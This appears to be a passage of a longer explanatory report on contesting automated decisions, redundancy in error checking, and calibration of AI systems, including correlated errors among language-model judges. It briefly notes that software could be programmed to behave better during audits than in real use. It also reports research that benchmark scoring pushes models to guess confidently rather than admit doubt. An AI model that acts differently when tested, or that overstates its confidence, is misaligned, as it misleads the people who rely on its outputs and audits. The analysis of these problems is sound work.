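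The case is far from a verdict. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add the filed-rate defence, which blocks claims that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The patients argue that the unlawful denials made them overpay for their insurance. Their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objected that UnitedHealth could have raised the defence in 2023. The magistrate judge allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies nearly all the allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. Without certification, the case covers only the named patients. By then, the estates of two more of these patients, Carol Clemens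 and William Hull, had replaced them in the lawsuit.

### What an appellant needs

Lokken's family appealed, but without the kind of internal records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce more than three years later. The right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR can likewise be of little use to someone who lacks the information to contest it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways in which a challenge to an automated decision can fail, each of which could happen to the woman with the car.

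| Type of failure | What happens to her | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The letter gives no reason. | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter mentions an unpaid debt, but she can't see which one or check its effect on her score. | Access to the data and a way to test it |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove the debt isn't hers, but nobody will hear her. | A right to appeal |
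| Forum without standards | An employee hears her but can decide however he likes. | Published criteria |
| Standards without remedies | The bank admits the mistake and leaves the refusal in place. | A duty to correct the result |

She also needs an answer in time, which isn't on Stewart's list. Someone paying $12,000 a month for care may run out of money before the appeal is decided.

European law has made the most progress on explanations. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The contract would have cost €10 a month (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation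 must enable her to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it applied to the complainant's data, but it doesn't have to publish its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court thought that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but that a complicated formula would not be. If a company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see. This is sensible, since otherwise the company alone would decide what is secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) discusses what the ruling means for companies.

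This ruling applies to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank couldn't avoid this duty by having an officer approve each refusal. But the article gives no right to a new decision, and the applicant may have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

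### Why an explanation may not be enough

A common way to explain a refusal is to describe a change that would have reversed it, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned $5,000 more". Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It helps someone who accepts the decision and wants to do better next time, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

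Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show why in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose the explanation reveals that an applicant with almost identical finances would have got the loan. If the two deserve the same treatment, the software must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which. The software may be right to reject her and wrong to approve the other applicant.

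They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the bank's own standards:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that the debt isn't hers, and the software approves her without it.
- **Missing evidence.** She shows the bank something the software never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank could have built ten models that predict equally well overall, of which six would refuse her and four would approve her.

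In the last case, at least four of the ten models are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. If the bank had no better reason to choose its model than any of the others, there is at least a 40% chance that it chose one that is wrong about her. That is a strong reason to have a person review the case, but a rather weak reason to approve the loan without a review.

An organisation can also choose which counterfactual to reveal. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. An employer that mentions only the experience is telling the truth but withholding the fact Kenji needs to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions.

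### 168 legal cases

Stewart tested the importance of evidence by collecting 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as credit, housing, health care and employment. Of these, 120 had ended by the time of the study. People who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those who had obtained none succeeded in one of 11. That one success, over fraud checks that locked people out of California's unemployment benefits, came from public outcry and pressure from legislators.

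The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. With access to evidence, people succeeded about 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Without access, all four people with a detailed explanation lost. The samples are very small, and this part of the study counts 13 finished cases without access instead of 11.

The gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly overstates the effect of having evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never reach court. People who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, which removes likely defeats from the count. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong, and that strength would then explain both the access to evidence and the victory.

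Two features of the study's design make the problem worse. Stewart searched regulators' records for settlements, consent decrees and formal findings, so investigations that produced none of these are largely missing. In borderline cases, he recorded people as having partial access if they could make a specific claim about the system, such as that it penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. People with specific claims would probably do better in court regardless of access.

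Eight people or groups had access to evidence and still lost. Stewart attributes six of these defeats to Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, although the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on other grounds. The study supports the conclusion that it is very hard to win without evidence, but it doesn't show how many of the people who now give up would win if they had it.

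### Testing the system with changed inputs

Stewart proposes that anyone who suffers a bad decision should be able to run altered versions of their own case through the software. They would have 30 days to ask for access and could make up to 50 queries. The organisation would have to run the queries on the version of the software that made the decision, and would return the new scores without revealing how the model works.

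In his example, a 58-year-old called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring system with a pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, though it doesn't win her the job, and the employer then has to justify the difference.

The woman with the car could easily run the test. If she deleted the unpaid debt, her score would rise from 590 to 660, above the bank's cut-off of 620. She would then know that the debt was why she was refused, and that it was worth getting the documents that prove it belongs to someone else. In Shavell's terms, the test would give her the knowledge that the letter left out. It would also save effort for an applicant whose score rose only to 600 without a disputed debt, because she would know that winning the dispute wouldn't get her the loan.

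But the test can't prove that the debt isn't hers, because the software will accept whatever she enters. It is also a poor way to detect an unlawful rule. A cancer patient in Colorado could have lowered her income on the screen and watched the system grant her Medicaid, but she would still have needed a lawyer to know that the income limit was illegal.

Discrimination is harder to test for than the effect of a single debt, because features can matter in combination. Huang and Grote give the example of a system that would still reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, but not if she were a white man. Five suspect features with one alternative each give 31 combinations to try, which fits within 50 queries, but six give 63. Stewart expects a standard set of 10 to 15 queries to cover the main protected characteristics, but a set that small would miss many combinations.

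Both sides could also abuse the tests. Applicants might use them to learn which false statements raise a score, although the limit on queries makes this harder. A company might program its software to behave better during tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart's answer is unannounced checks by regulators, which would work only if the regulators had enough staff and expertise.

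Most people would probably never ask for a test, which makes the scheme affordable but also means that testing would have the same low take-up as appeals. Stewart notes that about 4% of US consumers with active credit dispute something on their credit reports each year. He suggests automatic standard tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded helpers, but concedes that many people would still need a professional. A bank could reduce these problems by running the obvious test itself and printing the result in the refusal letter: "Without this debt, we would have approved your loan."

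The proposal is weakest when a person makes the decision after seeing the software's output. Lokken's family could have fed nH Predict a hundred versions of his case and learned how its estimate changed, but they would not have learned whether a doctor had felt free to ignore it. Stewart would make the organisation explain why the score was so sensitive or, if the score hadn't influenced anyone, why it used the software. That is a good question for an insurer, but checking the answer would still require the staff records that the patients in Minnesota spent more than two years trying to get.

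## When does a second check reduce errors?

Few people appeal a refusal, so a bank that wants to find its mistakes has to look for some of them itself. It could have a second person or a second piece of software repeat the first check. How much this helps depends mostly on how often the second checker misses the same errors as the first, and partly on what happens when the two disagree.

### A reliable whole from unreliable parts

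In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping government agencies could form a reliable whole even if each was unreliable, because one could do what another had failed to do. Reformers tended to see such overlap as a waste of money. Landau made the same argument about airliners. He had once asked a pilot how he had landed one with a faulty rudder, and the pilot said he had made up for it with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are highly redundant.

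Overlap also helps to reveal mistakes. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), warned that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Colorado's benefits offices had this problem because they all used the same system and had no second answer to compare with the system's.

Landau's argument rests on the arithmetic of independent checks. If each of *n* checkers misses an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all miss it with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, two checkers both miss 1% of errors, and three all miss 0.1%.

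Two loan officers who read the same file are rarely that independent. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the officers miss exactly the same errors. When the first officer misses an error, the second misses it too with probability *p* + *r* × (1 − *p*). Multiplying this by *p* gives the probability that both miss it:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

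If *p* is 10% and *r* is 0.5, both officers miss 1% plus 4.5%, or 5.5%, of wrong refusals. Out of 300 wrong refusals, one officer would miss 30, two independent officers would both miss 3, and two officers with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 16 or 17. The second officer costs the bank the same whether or not the two officers' misses are correlated.

Officers' misses can be correlated even if the officers never talk to each other, because their screens may leave out the same facts and some errors are harder for everyone to catch.

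### When two checkers disagree

The bank also needs a rule for disagreements. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 40% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 2% of correct ones. If either of two such reviewers can reverse a decision, they catch more errors but also wrongly reverse more correct decisions. If each wrongly reverses a share *f* of correct decisions, independently of the other, together they wrongly reverse a share 1 − (1 − *f*)², which is nearly 4% when *f* is 2%. If the bank reverses a decision only when both reviewers agree to, the share falls to *f*², or 0.04%.

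The table applies both rules to 10,000 decisions, of which the software got 300 wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | New errors | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| One reviewer | 120 | 194 | 374 |
| Either of two can reverse, independent | 192 | 384 | 492 |
| Either of two can reverse, *r* = 0.5 | 156 | 289 | 433 |
| Both must agree, independent | 48 | 4 | 256 |
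| Both must agree, *r* = 0.5 | 84 | 99 | 315 |

Adding a second reviewer who can reverse decisions alone makes this bank's results considerably worse. Requiring both reviewers to agree before reversing a decision is the only arrangement that produces fewer errors than having no reviewer, and only if the two are independent. Even then, 252 of the 300 original errors remain. An agency that worries most about wrongly stopping benefits might still let either reviewer reverse a decision to stop them.

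A third option is to treat disagreement as a reason to look harder. The two independent reviewers would disagree about 524 of the 10,000 decisions, and the bank could send only those to someone with time to telephone the applicant.

### What people do when they know about the other check

The formulas treat *p* as fixed, which assumes that a person checks just as carefully with a colleague as without one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this assumption can be dangerous. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thought more guards could make the sites less secure.

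His first objection was common-cause failure. Guards can share a weakness, and an added guard can also introduce one, because that guard might help a thief from the inside. Likewise, an extra loan officer could leak credit files.

He also expected people to rely on one another to do the work, which he called social shirking. A loan officer who knows that a colleague will check the same refusal may look less carefully, and the colleague may do the same. If two officers each miss 32% of errors independently, together they miss about 10%. Adding a second officer therefore doesn't reduce errors if sharing the job raises each officer's miss rate from 10% to 32%.

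Sagan's remaining objection was that a backup encourages people to take more risks. The bank's managers might decide that, with two officers on every file, each could handle 800 cases a day instead of 400. Each officer would then have 36 seconds per case, and the bank would have given up the extra safety to work faster. Managers might also let the software decide larger loans.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these problems arise almost anywhere someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Sagan was not the first to question the assumption that effort is fixed. Earlier work on overlapping agencies had treated what each agency does as given, but Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, let the agencies choose how hard to work. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*,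 had already proposed that a person's effort depends on how reliable they think the other checks are. On that view, a second officer with an excellent reputation may harm the first officer's work more than a mediocre one would.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone in an aviation experiment. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag, and to follow an automated instruction that other information contradicted. The experiment doesn't show whether the crew members shirked or were misled by the same display. A bank would need to know which, because hiding the officers' answers from each other would not fix a misleading screen.

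### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Checkers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers first proposed N-version programming in 1978 as a way to make software more reliable. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The expected gain depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

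Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

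Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Several students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the slips peculiar to one programmer but leave the misunderstandings that many programmers share. If that is right, the errors that survive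 a bank's first check are the ones that a second, similar check is most likely to miss.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who criticized the experiment. The participants were students rather than professional engineers, which is an obvious concern, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

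Knight and Leveson explicitly denied that their results show duplication is useless, although the results are sometimes read that way. In their published counts, the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two programs failed together on only about 37, so a majority vote would have removed roughly 95% of the failures. That is still far more than the one or so failures that would be expected if the programs failed independently.

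### Two radiologists, or one and a machine

Breast screening is the best-tested case of a second check on human decisions. Many programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they read it independently, and a consensus conference may settle doubtful cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion.

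Double reading of mammograms finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,300 women, but it requires a second reading for all of them and may cause more false alarms.

Figures in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* allow a rough estimate of how independent the two readings are. They cover 2,041 cancers, including 562 interval cancers, which were found between screening rounds. The first reader flagged 63.7% of them, and the combined reading found 73.9%. If the second reader had been equally good and independent, the two would have missed about 13% of the cancers, but they missed 26%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.56. The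 correlation isn't necessarily the radiologists' fault, since some of the cancers were probably invisible on the image or had not yet formed. A consensus meeting can also dismiss a cancer that one reader had flagged.

The researchers also ran AI software on the same images, set to flag as many of the cancers as the first reader had. The software caught more of the interval cancers (139 of 562, compared with the first reader's 39) but fewer of the cancers that screening had found. So a machine that is no better than a radiologist can still be a useful second check, because its misses overlap less with the radiologist's.

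The Swedish MASAI trial tested this with about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were roughly a tenth of the total. In earlier studies, this highest-risk group had contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found, so the trial kept the second radiologist for the examinations most likely to show cancer.

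The software also helped the radiologists read the images. It showed them every risk score and marked suspicious areas for scores of 8 or more. The radiologists were supposed to read each image without the marks before looking at them. The researchers told them to call back women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
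|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

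*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover interval cancers. These matter because a programme could raise its count by finding harmless cancers while still missing dangerous ones. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

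The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the last two counts add up to 420 with AI and 355 without. Some of the extra 65 may be cancers that would have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, in which case early detection could help those women. Others may never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

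MASAI is therefore strong evidence that a programme can drop most second readings if it adds this software. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images. The software also wasn't an independent check, because the radiologists saw its scores. It was independent in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, where two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to the consensus conference even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading, but it saves no initial readings.

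Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Asking one AI model to check another

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made this cheap, and people are experimenting with it again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. A bank could just as easily ask one model to check another's decisions. Whether it should do so depends largely on how correlated the models' errors are, which several research groups have measured.

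In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company were more likely to share mistakes, but so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

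The researchers also simulated a job market with real CVs and 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom every employer was right to reject. But someone who tries another employer after a rejection is relying on redundancy, and a second attempt helps less when employers use similar software.

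Newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. With *p* at 8%, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two of them are both wrong, so a second model would miss about 60% of the first one's errors.

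A weaker model can be a more independent checker, but it also raises more false alarms, which someone has to deal with. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Suppose a leading model gives 1,000 answers and 80 are wrong. By a rough calculation from these figures, a second leading model would dispute 32 of the wrong answers and 32 of the correct ones, while a small model would dispute about 44 of the wrong answers and about 300 of the correct ones.

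These correlations may be somewhat too high. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of the answer key and found that the correlation barely changed, but they did this with the small models. For models marked wrong on 8% of questions, a 2% error rate in the answer key could account for a quarter of their apparent mistakes.

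Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with similar correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

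Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between four and six independent votes on such tasks. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Forecasting avoids this problem because predictions can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

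A test on legal questions is closer to the decisions that banks and agencies make. When several models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority sometimes outvoted it.

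Nobody has a full explanation for the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with a different type of AI judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders as possible causes, but its data can't distinguish between them.

A bank can't ensure that its second model makes different errors just by buying it from a different company. In Kohli's test, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Agreement between two models is still some evidence that a decision is right, but much weaker than it appears. It would be better to give the second model different information, such as a file from another credit bureau, or a different task, such as comparing the address on each debt with the applicant's. The bank should then test the pair on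 cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong, because that can't be worked out from each model's accuracy alone.

### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second human check in one situation, remote biometric identification. This means identifying someone from a distance, typically by comparing a face on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

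This arrangement requires both officers to agree before the organisation acts on an accusation. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 40% of the false matches. Two independent officers would both confirm 16% of them, and two with a correlation of 0.5 would both confirm 28%. Either way, fewer false matches would get through than with one officer. The rule would also lose some true matches, since one doubtful officer is enough to stop the organisation from acting.

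However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people whom an error would harm most may not get a second check.

Where the rule does apply, "separately" may not mean independently. The Act's preamble says that the two people can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. The article doesn't require the second person to decide without knowing the first one's answer. Both will usually compare the same blurred image with the same candidate, knowing that the software has matched the two. If the candidate is someone else who looks very much like the person on camera, both may well confirm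 the wrong match.

Nobody can yet measure how this works under the Act, because the duty does not begin until December 2027. The results for flight crews give little reason to expect the two officers to judge independently. An organisation could make independent judgements more likely by hiding the software's score and the other officer's answer from whoever checks second. It could also plant false matches and record how often both officers confirm them.

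## How can a system be designed to acknowledge that it may be wrong?

Checking every case twice is expensive, so a bank would rather recheck only the refusals most likely to be wrong. To find them, it needs some indication of how reliable each refusal is. Software can provide this for a single case, for example by marking a refusal "8% chance of error". A developer can publish how often the system errs and where it performs badly. An organisation or a court can let people challenge any output, however low its estimated chance of error.

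With a published error rate of 3%, the bank can expect about 300 wrong refusals in 10,000, but it cannot identify them from the rate alone. The published figures can still be useful if they are detailed enough. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers break them down by group and by conditions of use, and Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to state the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Flagging individual cases as possibly wrong narrows the search much further, but only for errors that the software can detect signs of. People affected by other errors have to find someone who will accept that the computer may be wrong, which hundreds of British post office managers were unable to do for years.

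### When to refer a case

Referral means that a system passes a case to a person because its own answer is too uncertain. The software makes a decision and estimates the chance that the decision is wrong. If that chance is above a threshold, the system holds the decision letter and puts the case in an officer's queue. Otherwise, it sends the letter.

The threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost, as the engineer C. K. Chow showed for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong refusal costs 2,000 euros, and a review costs 50 euros and always gets the right answer. If the chance of error is *e*, sending the refusal unreviewed does an expected 2,000 × *e* euros of harm. Review is worth its price when that exceeds 50 euros, so the bank should refer every case in which

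*e* > 50 / 2,000 = 2.5%.

Suppose the software sorts 10,000 refusals into three groups, and its estimates are right.

| Estimated chance of error | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Cost of reviewing them all | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 | €400,000 | €80,000 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 | €75,000 | €120,000 |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | €25,000 | €400,000 |

Referring the 4% and 40% groups costs the bank €100,000 and avoids €520,000 of harm. Reviewing the rest would cost another €400,000 and avoid only €80,000.

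Real reviewers err, which raises the threshold. As before, *h* is the share of wrong refusals the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct ones the reviewer reverses. If a review costs *R*, a wrong refusal *L* and a wrong grant *G*, the threshold becomes

(*R* + *f* × *G*) / (*h* × *L* + *f* × *G*).

If cases go to the reviewer from the earlier examples, who corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions, and a wrong grant also costs 2,000 euros, the threshold for referral rises from 2.5% to about 10.7%. The bank should then stop referring the 4% group, where this reviewer would correct 24 wrong refusals and make about 29 wrong grants.

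The bank might do better to pay for more accurate reviews. Suppose a €100 review, twice the current price, catches 90% of wrong refusals and wrongly reverses only 0.5% of correct ones. The net benefit of reviewing the 500 most doubtful cases would then rise from about €123,000 to €307,000.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. The applicant bears most of the 2,000 euros, while the bank pays for the review. If a wrong refusal costs the bank only 200 euros in lost profit, and it ignores the applicant's loss, its threshold with a perfect reviewer is 25%. It would then save money by leaving the 60 wrong refusals in the 4% group uncorrected. A regulator should therefore ask how a bank chose its threshold, as well as whether it has a referral system.

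Referral has done well in tests on past medical cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested a method called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). It learns from old cases when the AI tends to be right and when the clinician tends to be right, then chooses between them. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The clinicians had made their decisions before the study, so the result doesn't show how they would behave if they knew they were seeing only doubtful images.

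### Ninety per cent sure

All of this requires the software's estimates to be calibrated. A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. To test this, the bank groups past decisions by confidence level, finds out what percentage of each group was right, and compares that percentage with the software's estimate. If decisions with an estimated 1% chance of error are wrong 5% of the time, the bank has been sending letters that it should have held.

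Calibration alone isn't enough, though. Software that assigned a 3% chance of error to each of the 10,000 refusals would be perfectly calibrated but useless for referral, since the bank would have to review all of them or none.

Software's error estimates can also be calibrated on average but badly wrong for a minority. Suppose it reports a 1% chance of error for each of 10,000 people, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. If 50 of the errors fall on 500 people with very common surnames, their true error rate is 10%, but nobody refers their cases because the reported risk is low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found a related problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). When image and text classifiers could decline the cases they were least confident about, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but it rose much less for some groups and fell for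 others.

A lender must also distinguish the probability that an applicant will repay from the probability that the applicant's file is correct. A credit score estimates only the first, and it can be an excellent prediction from the file even when the file contains somebody else's debts. The woman who wanted the car loan scored 590 against a cut-off of 620, so a bank that referred only scores within 20 points of the cut-off would not review her case. Refusing her was a confident error, because the software assumed that the stranger's debt was hers. To refer her case, the bank would need a separate estimate of whether each debt belongs to the applicant, which might use mismatched addresses and birth dates.

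### Auditing the cases nobody doubts

If reviewers see only the cases the software marks as doubtful, the bank can't measure how many errors the software makes in the rest. Any retraining based on those reviews will improve the software mostly on the kinds of cases it already marks as doubtful.

The bank can fill the gap by picking some of the unreferred cases at random and investigating them thoroughly, using evidence that the software didn't have. In the example, it might spend €20,000 auditing 400 of the 8,000 refusals with an estimated 0.5% chance of error. If the estimate is right, the auditors should find about two errors. If they find none, the true error rate is probably below 3/400, or 0.75%.

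If they find 12, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, with a plausible range of about 1.6% to 5.2%. In that case, the software's estimate was far too low, and the whole group may belong above the 2.5% threshold. Before reviewing all 8,000, the bank should look at what the 12 have in common. If most of them involve mixed-up credit files, a simple check of names and addresses could find many of the others.

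The audit is worth its cost because it reveals when the estimates behind every other decision are wrong. The errors it corrects would not justify the expense on their own, since correcting two wrong refusals avoids only €4,000 of harm. Managers looking for savings may therefore be tempted to cut the audit, especially after a few years in which it has found nothing.

Cases for review have to be chosen at random. Complaints come from people who know or suspect that something is wrong, and officers who pick cases by instinct tend to pick the kind that has caused trouble before.

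### Language models and the incentive to guess

Language models can express doubt about almost anything, which could help them refer uncertain cases to people, but their confidence does not always match their accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the two on a multiple-choice test. Before the final stages of training, the probabilities that the model assigned to answers were within about one percentage point of its accuracy on average. After the training that turned it into a helpful assistant, the gap was about seven points.

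Asking a model how sure it is has worked less well. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the models tested mostly reported confidence between 80% and 100%, including when they were wrong. Such scores are of little use to a bank that needs to separate a 1% chance of error from a 4% chance. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) also found that models were overconfident, though larger models were less so. Asking the same question 100 times worked better, since answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so repetition is a weak check on its confident errors.

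Newer models have overtaken all of these, and a bank would have to test the one it uses on its own cases. OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in September 2025 that is likely to stay relevant for longer than the figures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that common tests lead models to guess rather than admit doubt. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting doubt earns none, so developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting doubt.

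OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
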